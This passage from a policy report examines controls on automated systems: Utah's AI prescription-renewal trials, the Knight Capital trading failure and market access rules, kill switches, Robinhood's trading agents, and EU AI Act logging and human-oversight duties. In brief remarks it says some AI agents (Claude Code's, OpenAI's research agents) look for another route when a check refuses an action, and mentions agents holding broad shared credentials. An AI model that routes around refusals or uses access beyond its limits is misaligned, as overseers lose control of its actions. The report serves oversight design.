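The state refused the next day. Boyd and the licensing division's director replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that the AI had to check the same clinical points, and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that it had acted outside a public meeting.

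This answers the demand for immediate suspension well, because a physician has to review each renewal in phase one before it goes through. It is less convincing as a response to the medical objection, which applies mainly to the later phases, where the state relied on data that phase one had not yet produced.

The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June, expressing concern and asking it to press for strong safeguards. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that at a meeting that month, board member James Sutton recalled that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". The board and the office have since formed a working group that discusses proposals before approval, which corrects the failure to consult the board but doesn't give it a veto.

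### The dispute over health records

The AI can see what pharmacies have dispensed to Ruth, but it does not have to obtain her medical record. A dispensing record would not show a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a hospital's decision to stop one of her drugs. The AI asks about recent illness, so Ruth may mention these, but she may not know or remember them.

In its May memorandum, the office considered three options. The first would require Doctronic to obtain either the record or the patient's agreement to a free video appointment before renewing a prescription. The second would have Doctronic recommend both and record the reason if a patient declined. The third would leave the rules unchanged. The office chose the second.

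The office argued that ordinary renewals often rest on equally little information. Doctors covering for a colleague approve refill requests from a queue, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, limited to 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed. But the office also admitted in its memorandum that these comparisons have limits, because a pharmacist may know the patient and past records are most useful in long-term illness.

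It also argues that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. The memorandum gives kidney results for patients on metformin, and thyroid tests, as examples of what a full record adds. It also proposes that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel have current lab values on file and see a physician at about day 90.

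The office's concern about access is legitimate, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But the strict option would not have excluded them, because they could have taken the free appointment. One video call seems little to ask of a patient who may then renew a drug for months, although some patients would decline it.

Ruth's own doctor may not learn of the renewal either, unless Ruth mentions it or the doctor looks it up. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their primary care doctors, but sends its refill data to Surescripts, where connected record systems can find it.

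The state has acted on some of the concerns about particular drugs by removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine, from the list.

### Widening the role

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, warned in JAMA Health Forum of "scope creep". According to TechTarget's summary of her argument, once an organisation has accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change the system significantly with less scrutiny than it first received.

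Doctronic wants a wider role. Pavelle calls the first drug list "very conservative" and hopes to add injectable drugs, including GLP-1s for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. The state says each agreement covers only one company, one product and a defined set of tasks. The office's director must approve any change to Doctronic's plan in writing and must consult the licensing division. The published changes so far have shortened the drug list, but the agreement does not specify what evidence the director would need before adding a drug.

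The programme as a whole has widened much faster. In October, before the independent reviewers of Doctronic had published anything, Utah announced three more trials. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported that these could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. One company, Nolla Health, will have its AI issue first prescriptions for acne, which Doctronic's AI may not do for any condition.

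Nolla's role is also limited to adults with milder acne and to medicines applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, then review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them. Permission to issue first prescriptions isn't necessarily riskier than permission to renew them, because wrongly prescribing an acne cream is usually less dangerous than wrongly renewing a blood thinner.

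State approval also does not override federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal trial, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Reviewing a renewal after it has gone out

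If the early rates held in phase two, 1,000 requests would send about 720 renewals straight to pharmacies. A physician reviewing those renewals beforehand would have questioned roughly 65, and a second physician would also have questioned about 22 of the 65. Physicians would still find these cases afterwards if they reviewed every decision, as the agreement requires. However, Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases. At that rate, physicians would see six or seven of the 65.

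The agreement also sets no deadline for the later review, though the state promised in its letter to the board that it would happen "soon after" the prescription. A physician who reviews Ruth's renewal within hours can phone the pharmacy before she collects it, while a review two weeks later can only limit the harm. The earlier review would work much like Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions.

There is a reasonable case for moving to later review. Physicians make mistakes too, and nobody in the trial has measured how often an ordinary renewal is wrong. Patients who run out of medicine can also be harmed while they wait for an appointment. The office's memorandum includes an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking medicines as prescribed. But the state acknowledges on its status page that it does not yet have robust evidence of the trial's benefits,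 so it can't compare the lives saved by faster renewals with the errors that physicians would have caught.

The required evidence is also vague. Doctronic's agreement lists how often the AI agrees with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 renewals and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both thresholds, as would the 97% it reached with a second physician's help. Legion may reach high agreement more easily because its AI renews a narrower range of medicines, but the wider range Doctronic handles is a reason for more caution.

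The published evidence does not justify moving physician review until after renewal for every drug on the list. It could be enough for low-risk groups such as allergy tablets if independent physicians confirmed the results against a pass mark set in advance. For blood thinners, the state would need far more than 250 cases, and until it has them, it would be safer to have a physician approve each renewal first.

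## Limits and stop controls in automated trading

When a program makes more than a thousand trades a second, nobody can approve each stock order the way a physician can approve a prescription renewal, which most patients can wait a few hours for. Brokers instead rely on software that compares each order with numerical limits, and firms also need a way to shut off a faulty program.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

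On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a large American broker, bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The program did not use AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

The program, SMARS, split a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg.

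Knight installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, because no written procedure required it.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

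Seven servers then processed their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. From 212 parent orders, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per parent order. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would have let almost all of them through.

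Staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. Its trades had moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

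### A limit that could not block anything

The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not linked this limit to any software that could block orders. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, a working limit would have stopped SMARS within about a second.

Senior staff saw the account growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed positions after each trade but not the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It raised no alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from. OpenAI's responders had a similar problem with the credential that many of its agents shared.

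One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic stop for certain strategies, so the firm knew how to build one. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data after the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

### The market access rule

Some brokers' customers, such as hedge funds, run their own trading programs and send orders to the exchange through the broker's connection. Brokers used to let some of them do this without checking the orders first, which was called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. The rule effectively prohibits naked access, according to *Market Access*, a guide from FINRA, the self-regulatory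 body for American brokers.

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* applies to the broker's own trading as well as its customers'. Its main requirements are:

- The broker's controls must block orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold set in advance. There must be a threshold for each customer's total and another for the broker's.
- They must block orders that look wrong in price or size, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
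- Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use the trading systems.
- The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks, with limited exceptions, so a trading customer cannot loosen them.
- The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The fourth requirement is a form of separation of duties. A hedge fund that expects a profitable day has reason to want a higher limit, but the broker may have to cover any loss.

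Judging by Knight's record, the annual review is the weakest of these requirements. Knight's staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate saying that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found this inadequate because the rule requires certification that the controls themselves comply.

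Brokers still make related mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of a December 2025 report, describes firms that set thresholds too high for their business, or raised them for a day without making sure they were lowered again. Others used several separate control systems and never looked at a customer's activity across all of them, and some let an exchange set their thresholds.

FINRA also distinguishes hard blocks, which keep an order from reaching the market, from soft blocks, which staff can release after a review. It recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. Coding agents' approval prompts work like soft blocks, but the developer usually only has to press a key. Requiring a written reason would slow developers down, so it is sensible for three prompts a week but not for fifty a day.

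### Orders that each pass their own limit

Suppose a broker lets a fund's program send buy orders of up to $50,000 each, with a total threshold of $1 million. A fault makes the program send ten $40,000 orders every second, each within the single-order limit. To stop them, the broker's software has to track their total, just as a refund service has to track the total of an agent's refunds.

A broker also has to count orders that are still waiting for a seller. If E is the value of the trades already made, O the value of the waiting orders and q the value of the new order, the software should allow the new order only when

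E + O + q ≤ $1,000,000

The twenty-fifth order brings the total to exactly $1 million, and the software refuses the next one, two and a half seconds after the fault began. Knight's position limits left out O. If the broker makes the same omission and learns of each trade five seconds late, three times as many orders get through:

| What the broker checks | Orders sent | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Each order by itself | 600 a minute, until someone notices | $24 million a minute |
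| Completed trades, reported five seconds late | 75 | $3 million |
| Completed trades and waiting orders | 25 | $1 million |

Knight could also have used a simpler check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The SEC criticised the firm for having no such control. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys them in lots of 100, the eleventh lot is an error. The firm doesn't have to estimate what amount would be dangerous, because the customer's order sets the limit.

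The broker's own threshold covers the combined risk from all its customers. If 200 customers each stay within $1 million, they can still expose the broker to $200 million in total. This could easily happen if many customers used agents built on the same AI model, since the agents might all react to a piece of news in the same way.

### Cancelling every order at once

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) covers firms that trade by algorithm. Its chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires each firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which it needs to know to cancel only some of its orders.

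ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities regulator, allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one button, provided that a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them. For example, the trading software described in CQG's *Emergency Controls* lets staff cancel orders by customer, account, trader, stock or algorithm. It asks for confirmation first, which takes a few seconds but may prevent someone from cancelling the wrong customer's orders.

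Cancelling orders alone would probably have done little for Knight, because SMARS would have replaced them at once. A firm also has to block new orders. The EU regulation requires firms that let clients use their market connection to have systems that can automatically block or cancel a client's orders.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires trading venues to have their own kill function. A venue must use it when a member asks because the member's systems can't delete its orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The venue can therefore cancel a firm's orders even if a faulty program has locked up the firm's computers.

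### What financial regulators say about AI agents

FINRA's annual report first included a section on AI agents in December 2025. FINRA's *GenAI* warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that long chains of reasoning can make their actions hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it does, but leaves those choices to the firms.

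The next report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA now suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. A quarter of FINRA's member firms reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, though this includes firms that use it only to summarise documents.

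The same report describes criminals using logins stolen from brokers' representatives. Each login opens every account the representative handles. An agent using such a login could access all of those accounts too, just as PocketOS's agent had the access that its founder's token gave it.

FINRA's advice is hard to apply to an agent whose job is to trade. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, the FINRA executive who co-leads its work on the subject, lists "trade execution agents" among the types that firms are beginning to explore. The post creates no new rules, but FINRA considers its existing rules technologically neutral, so a broker with market access must apply the same pre-trade checks to an agent's order as to any other.

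Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has focused on responsibility. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when the firm uses agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also addresses technology providers and social media platforms. In the United States, Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman for the agency's view of agentic trading on retail platforms, including what brokers and AI developers should be responsible for.

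### Agents that trade and pay at Robinhood

Robinhood, an American broker for private investors, opened its systems to customers' own AI agents in May 2026. An agent connects through the Model Context Protocol and can place stock trades without the customer approving each one. Robinhood (2026) describes these limits:

| | Trading | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can use | A separate account holding only what the customer deposits | A separate virtual card |
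| Cumulative limit | The money in that account | A spending limit that only the customer can change |
| Human approval | A preview of the order "when appropriate" | Optional, for every purchase |
| Record | A notification of each trade and a live activity feed | Expense history in the app |
| Stop | Disconnect the agent | Delete the card |

The separate account is a good control because it limits losses whatever the agent decides. If a customer deposits $1,000 and the account cannot borrow, the agent can't lose more than $1,000. But the agent can still trade the same money hundreds of times or put all of it into one bad stock. The checks in the market access rule would not prevent that either, because they are meant to protect the broker and the market from orders that are too large or plainly mistaken.

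Robinhood promises in its announcement that customers can disconnect an agent at any time, but warns in the disclosures that agents may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Both can be true, because a customer who is asleep won't read the notifications. Robinhood also says its support team can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it doesn't monitor or audit these agents. It assigns all the risk of the agents' orders to the customer.

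The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, about one for every 400 Robinhood customers, and mostly used them to experiment. In September, Robinhood introduced its own agents. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Robinhood had disclaimed supervision of agents that customers brought from elsewhere, but it could hardly do so for its own.

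### Which controls work outside trading

A stock order consists of a few fields, such as the stock, direction, quantity, price and account. Software can compare the quantity with a threshold and the price with the current market price. An agent's action may be an email or a command that runs a program, and neither has a market price.

The controls transfer well when an agent's action contains a number and the organisation has something to compare it with. A refund should not exceed what the customer paid, and the benefits office should not pay Novak twice for March. These checks are equivalent to comparing child orders with their parent. An organisation can also cap how many files an agent deletes in an hour or how many people it emails, which would stop a runaway series of actions but not a single harmful email.

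Two safeguards from automated trading can be applied to every kind of agent action. Someone other than the user of a limit controls it, and each order can be traced to the algorithm that sent it, as European rules require. For agents, such tracing requires a separate identity for each run, which OpenAI's research agents lacked.

Other controls lose much of their value when applied to agents. A broker can list and cancel every unexecuted order, but no such list exists for an agent that has started programs on several computers and written to people outside the company. An annual review is also too slow for a system whose model may change several times a year. Trading software like SMARS does not look for another route when a check refuses an order, but Claude Code's agent does, and OpenAI's research agents did too. A limit on an agent therefore has to cover every route to the action, including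 routes that nobody expects it to use.

### What a sudden stop can damage

ESMA wants firms to have "adequate and gradual procedures" for the kill function, to limit the risk of disorderly markets. If a firm provides many of the offers to buy a stock and withdraws them all at once, sellers may find few buyers left and the price can fall sharply. Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares and SMARS for about 1%, so disconnecting only SMARS would have stopped the faulty orders with far less disruption than disconnecting the whole firm.

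A stop can also leave the firm itself with a half-finished transaction. Suppose a program buys $10 million of shares and places an order to sell share futures, which are contracts to trade shares later at a price fixed now. Selling the futures would offset a loss on the shares, because the seller gains if share prices fall. If someone cancels everything after the purchase but before the futures sale, the firm bears the full risk of the shares, and a 3% fall would cost it $300,000. Somebody then has to decide whether to sell the shares or complete the hedge by hand, as Knight had to deal with $6.65 billion of positions after its orders stopped.

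Agents can leave work half done in the same way. If a security officer stops one while it is moving customer records between databases, some records may be in both and others in neither. Engineers can avoid this by grouping the steps into a transaction, so that all of them take effect or none do. That works inside one database but rarely across several companies' systems. Where it doesn't work, the organisation needs a person who can finish or undo the job, and a log that shows which steps the agent completed.

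The harm from stopping a system also depends on who is waiting for the result. If Utah shut down a prescription system that patients relied on, some of them would run out of medicine unless physicians took over the queue. Stopping OpenAI's cybersecurity test in June would only have wasted some computing time and delayed a result.

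## The EU's rules on logs and human oversight for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act makes logging, human oversight and incident reporting legal duties. People who oversee a high-risk AI system must also be able to halt it "in a safe state", according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, so the stop control must take half-finished work into account.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices and lifts. The main duties will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

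### Providers and deployers

A provider develops an AI system, or pays someone else to develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints the main articles that divide the duties between them:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build a system that records events automatically (Article 12) and keep the logs it controls (Article 19) | Keep the logs it controls (Article 26) |
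| Oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so (Article 26) |
| Suspected danger | Correct the system (Article 20) | Suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities (Article 26) |
| Serious incident | Report it to the authorities (Article 73) | Inform the provider immediately, then the authorities (Article 26) |

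Providers and deployers must both keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. If the provider runs the system on its own servers, the deployer may have no logs at all, so the deployer's contract should guarantee access to them. Six months can also be too short, since a person may discover a wrong decision a year later. The Act requires a period that suits the system's purpose, which for benefits decisions should at least cover the time allowed for appeals.

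An organisation can become a provider without selling anything. If the benefits office connected a general-purpose agent to its case files and let it judge who qualifies for support, the office would be changing the agent's purpose and would take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The company that supplied the agent would then have to give the office technical documents, access for testing and information about known failures. The company can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying beforehand that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An office that ignored such a clause would still have to meet all the provider's duties, but with little of the information it needs to do so.

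### A decision to end housing support

Suppose that in 2028 the benefits office buys a new system that checks whether claimants still qualify for housing support. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, so this one is high-risk. Before using it, the office must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The office must also tell claimants that it uses the system.

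The system recommends ending Novak's payments because it attributed another man's wages to him. The office has assigned his caseworker, Anna, to oversee the recommendation.

The system must log events automatically. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives three purposes for the log: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The article doesn't list what a benefits system has to record. Nobody could trace the error to the wrong man's wages if the log held only the time, the software version and the recommendation, though a provider might argue that those entries are enough. A useful log would also include the records the system consulted, the reason for its recommendation, and what Anna did in response.

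The office and its auditor can read the logs the office holds. The market surveillance authority can request logs from the provider, and the office must cooperate with the authority. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. The Act gives Novak no right to read the log, but Article 86 entitles him to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for it, which may be enough for him to recognise that the wages aren't his.

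Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that Anna can disregard, override or reverse its output, and Article 26 requires the office to give her the authority to do so. But neither article requires her to check every recommendation. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy, so the office could decide that she reviews only some cases. EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person.

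If Anna notices that the wages come from a city where Novak has never lived, she can reject the recommendation and keep his payments going. She may also suspect the system has mixed up other claimants too. If the office has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend the system. Caseworkers then have to process the claims by hand, and the Act doesn't say how the office should prepare for that.

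The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that it also covers breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. One mixed-up wage record would probably fall outside the definition. But if the system mostly mixed up people with foreign names, it could breach EU rules against discrimination, and the office would have to treat the pattern as a serious incident.

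The provider would then have to report as soon as it had established that the system had probably caused the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets outer limits:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The period can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so if the office waits ten days to tell the provider, the provider may have only five left. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, but must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This rule is sensible because changes can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July 2026, for example, it erased the messages its agents had left there. The authority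 has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

After documenting the Medicare breach, OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia, which is longer than these deadlines allow. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems on the EU market, and OpenAI's research agent was not one. Latham & Watkins notes that Article 55 separately requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

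### Two people for a face match

The Act is much more precise about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced the match and the names of the people who checked it.

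If each checker misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). If the second checker sees the first one's answer and simply agrees, the rate stays near 30%. Requiring the checkers to confirm matches separately is therefore as important as the number of checkers. Even when they work separately, two very similar faces may well mislead both.

The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The exception can remove the second check where people most need it, because a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

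### Permissions for agents

The Act regulates systems mainly by what people use them for. It does not specify which tools an agent may use, how long its credentials may last or how quickly someone must be able to revoke them. A provider could give Anna a good screen for overruling the agent's recommendations while the agent held a token giving it access to the whole benefits database. Article 14's stop button would let her halt the agent, but would not necessarily cancel that token.

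The Act also does not require a separate identity for each agent or each run. A log could therefore be automatic and complete but still record everything under one shared account, as Artifactory's did. Articles 9 and 15, on risk management and cybersecurity, could lead a careful provider to narrow an agent's permissions. But they leave the choice of method to the provider, so an authority that wanted to require least privilege would have to rely on the articles' general wording.

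The amendment that changed the dates, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes for the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems. The code helps show which bodies may assess agents but sets no requirements for the agents. The amended Act also requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the articles on logging, oversight and deployers' duties. Those guidelines would be a good place to explain what an agent's log should contain and which actions need a human's approval.

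Technical standards could supply more of the detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that the provider complies with the part of the law the standard covers. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on logging, human oversight and other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*.

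Work on the standards is late. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN-CENELEC announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The draft logging standard went out for comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that neither this draft nor a related international standard was final in early June.

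The draft has sections on choosing which events to log, storing and protecting the logs, and supporting deployers who monitor a system. It also covers continual reassessment of what to log, which would suit an agent whose tools change every few months. Because the draft applies to every sector, providers will still have to work out what a benefits system, for example, should record. The draft doesn't cover Article 14's oversight duties. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, is devoted to that article, but following it does not give a provider the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does.

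### Why the EU postponed the duties

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect six days before that date and delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for Annex I products by 12 months.

The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules mainly because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Both institutions thought keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than could be justified. A small company could fairly complain if it had to pay for a compliance system in August and rebuild it when the standard arrived the next year.

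More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the EU's wider package of digital reforms in November 2025, calling it a rollback of people's rights. The delay to the AI Act leaves people like Novak without the new protections while public authorities continue to use AI. Some duties don't depend on a technical standard, so a benefits office can keep its logs for six months and assign a trained person with the authority to overrule the system before CEN and CENELEC finish their work.

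The exemption for older systems adds to the problem, because the Act will apply to a system already in use before the new start date only if someone later makes a significant change to its design. A system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. If the benefits office started using its system in November 2027, it could wait almost three more years to comply. A private employer's system for screening applicants has no final deadline. The provider can also keep selling new copies of an exempt system if the design stays the same.

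This gives providers a reason to release systems before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes, including ones that would make the systems safer. The exemption may not last long, since providers update AI systems often, but that will depend on what authorities count as a significant change.

The incident-reporting rules start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, because the amendment postponed only part of the Act. The postponed part includes the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful that the reporting duty covers any system before December 2027. Article 73 set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the Commission's guidance on reporting, but the Commission did not publish even a draft for comment until 26 September, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025).

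### Green's objection to human oversight

Oversight under Article 14 works only if someone notices when the system is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that governments have relied on people to notice such errors without checking that they can. He compared 41 policies that require this oversight with research on how people use algorithms' advice.

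He argues that the research suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them, because they often follow wrong advice and sometimes override good advice. He concludes that the policies leave an algorithm's flaws in place while giving the public a reason to accept it, and make it easier for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility. If Anna had approved the end of Novak's payments, she would take the blame for a fault in software she didn't choose or design, because the vendor could say that its instructions told users to check the wages, and the office could say that it had trained her.

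Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could start.

The AI Act was still a proposal when he wrote, and his objection only partly applies to the final law. The Act also requires risk management, data quality and accuracy, and human oversight is meant to protect against the risks that remain. However, in the assessment it has to complete, the benefits office must describe its oversight but doesn't have to say whether anyone has tested it.

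### Experiments on wrong advice

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Several experiments suggest that awareness isn't enough to prevent it.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to judge its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the cases. This group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no inserted errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so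 the training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it.

Experience offers some protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

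| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Only five of the 27 radiologists were very experienced, so the last row is less certain than the others. Even this group gave the wrong answer on more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. A real system would normally make fewer errors than 12 in 40, so radiologists would have even less reason to expect one.

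The European Commission's own research centre studied discrimination, a harm closer to those in Annex III. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This is a serious problem because the law relies on overseers to protect fundamental rights. Discrimination can be hard to see in a single case, because each rejection may look reasonable on its own. A statistical check of a thousand decisions is better suited to finding it than a caseworker reading them one by one.

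### When review adds errors

An overseer can also make a correct decision worse. Let e be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those that the overseer corrects, and o the share of correct recommendations that the overseer wrongly overrides. The share of wrong final decisions is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × o

Suppose the benefits system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. If Anna corrects 40% of the wrong ones, 30 remain. If she also overrides 1% of the 950 correct ones, she adds about 10 errors, for a total of 40, still fewer than the original 50. If she overrides 3% of the correct ones, she adds about 29, and the total rises to 59, more than if she had accepted every recommendation. In this example, her review reduces the number of errors only if she overrides fewer than about 2.1% of the correct recommendations.

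If the system made only 10 errors in 1,000, that limit would fall to about 0.4%. An overseer is therefore less likely to improve the overall accuracy of a good system, although some corrections may matter more than others. Wrongly ending a family's housing support usually does more harm than paying one claimant for an extra month, so an office could reasonably accept several such overpayments to prevent one wrongful termination.

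### What helps overseers

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decided which reports to investigate using a computer's risk score as an aid, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

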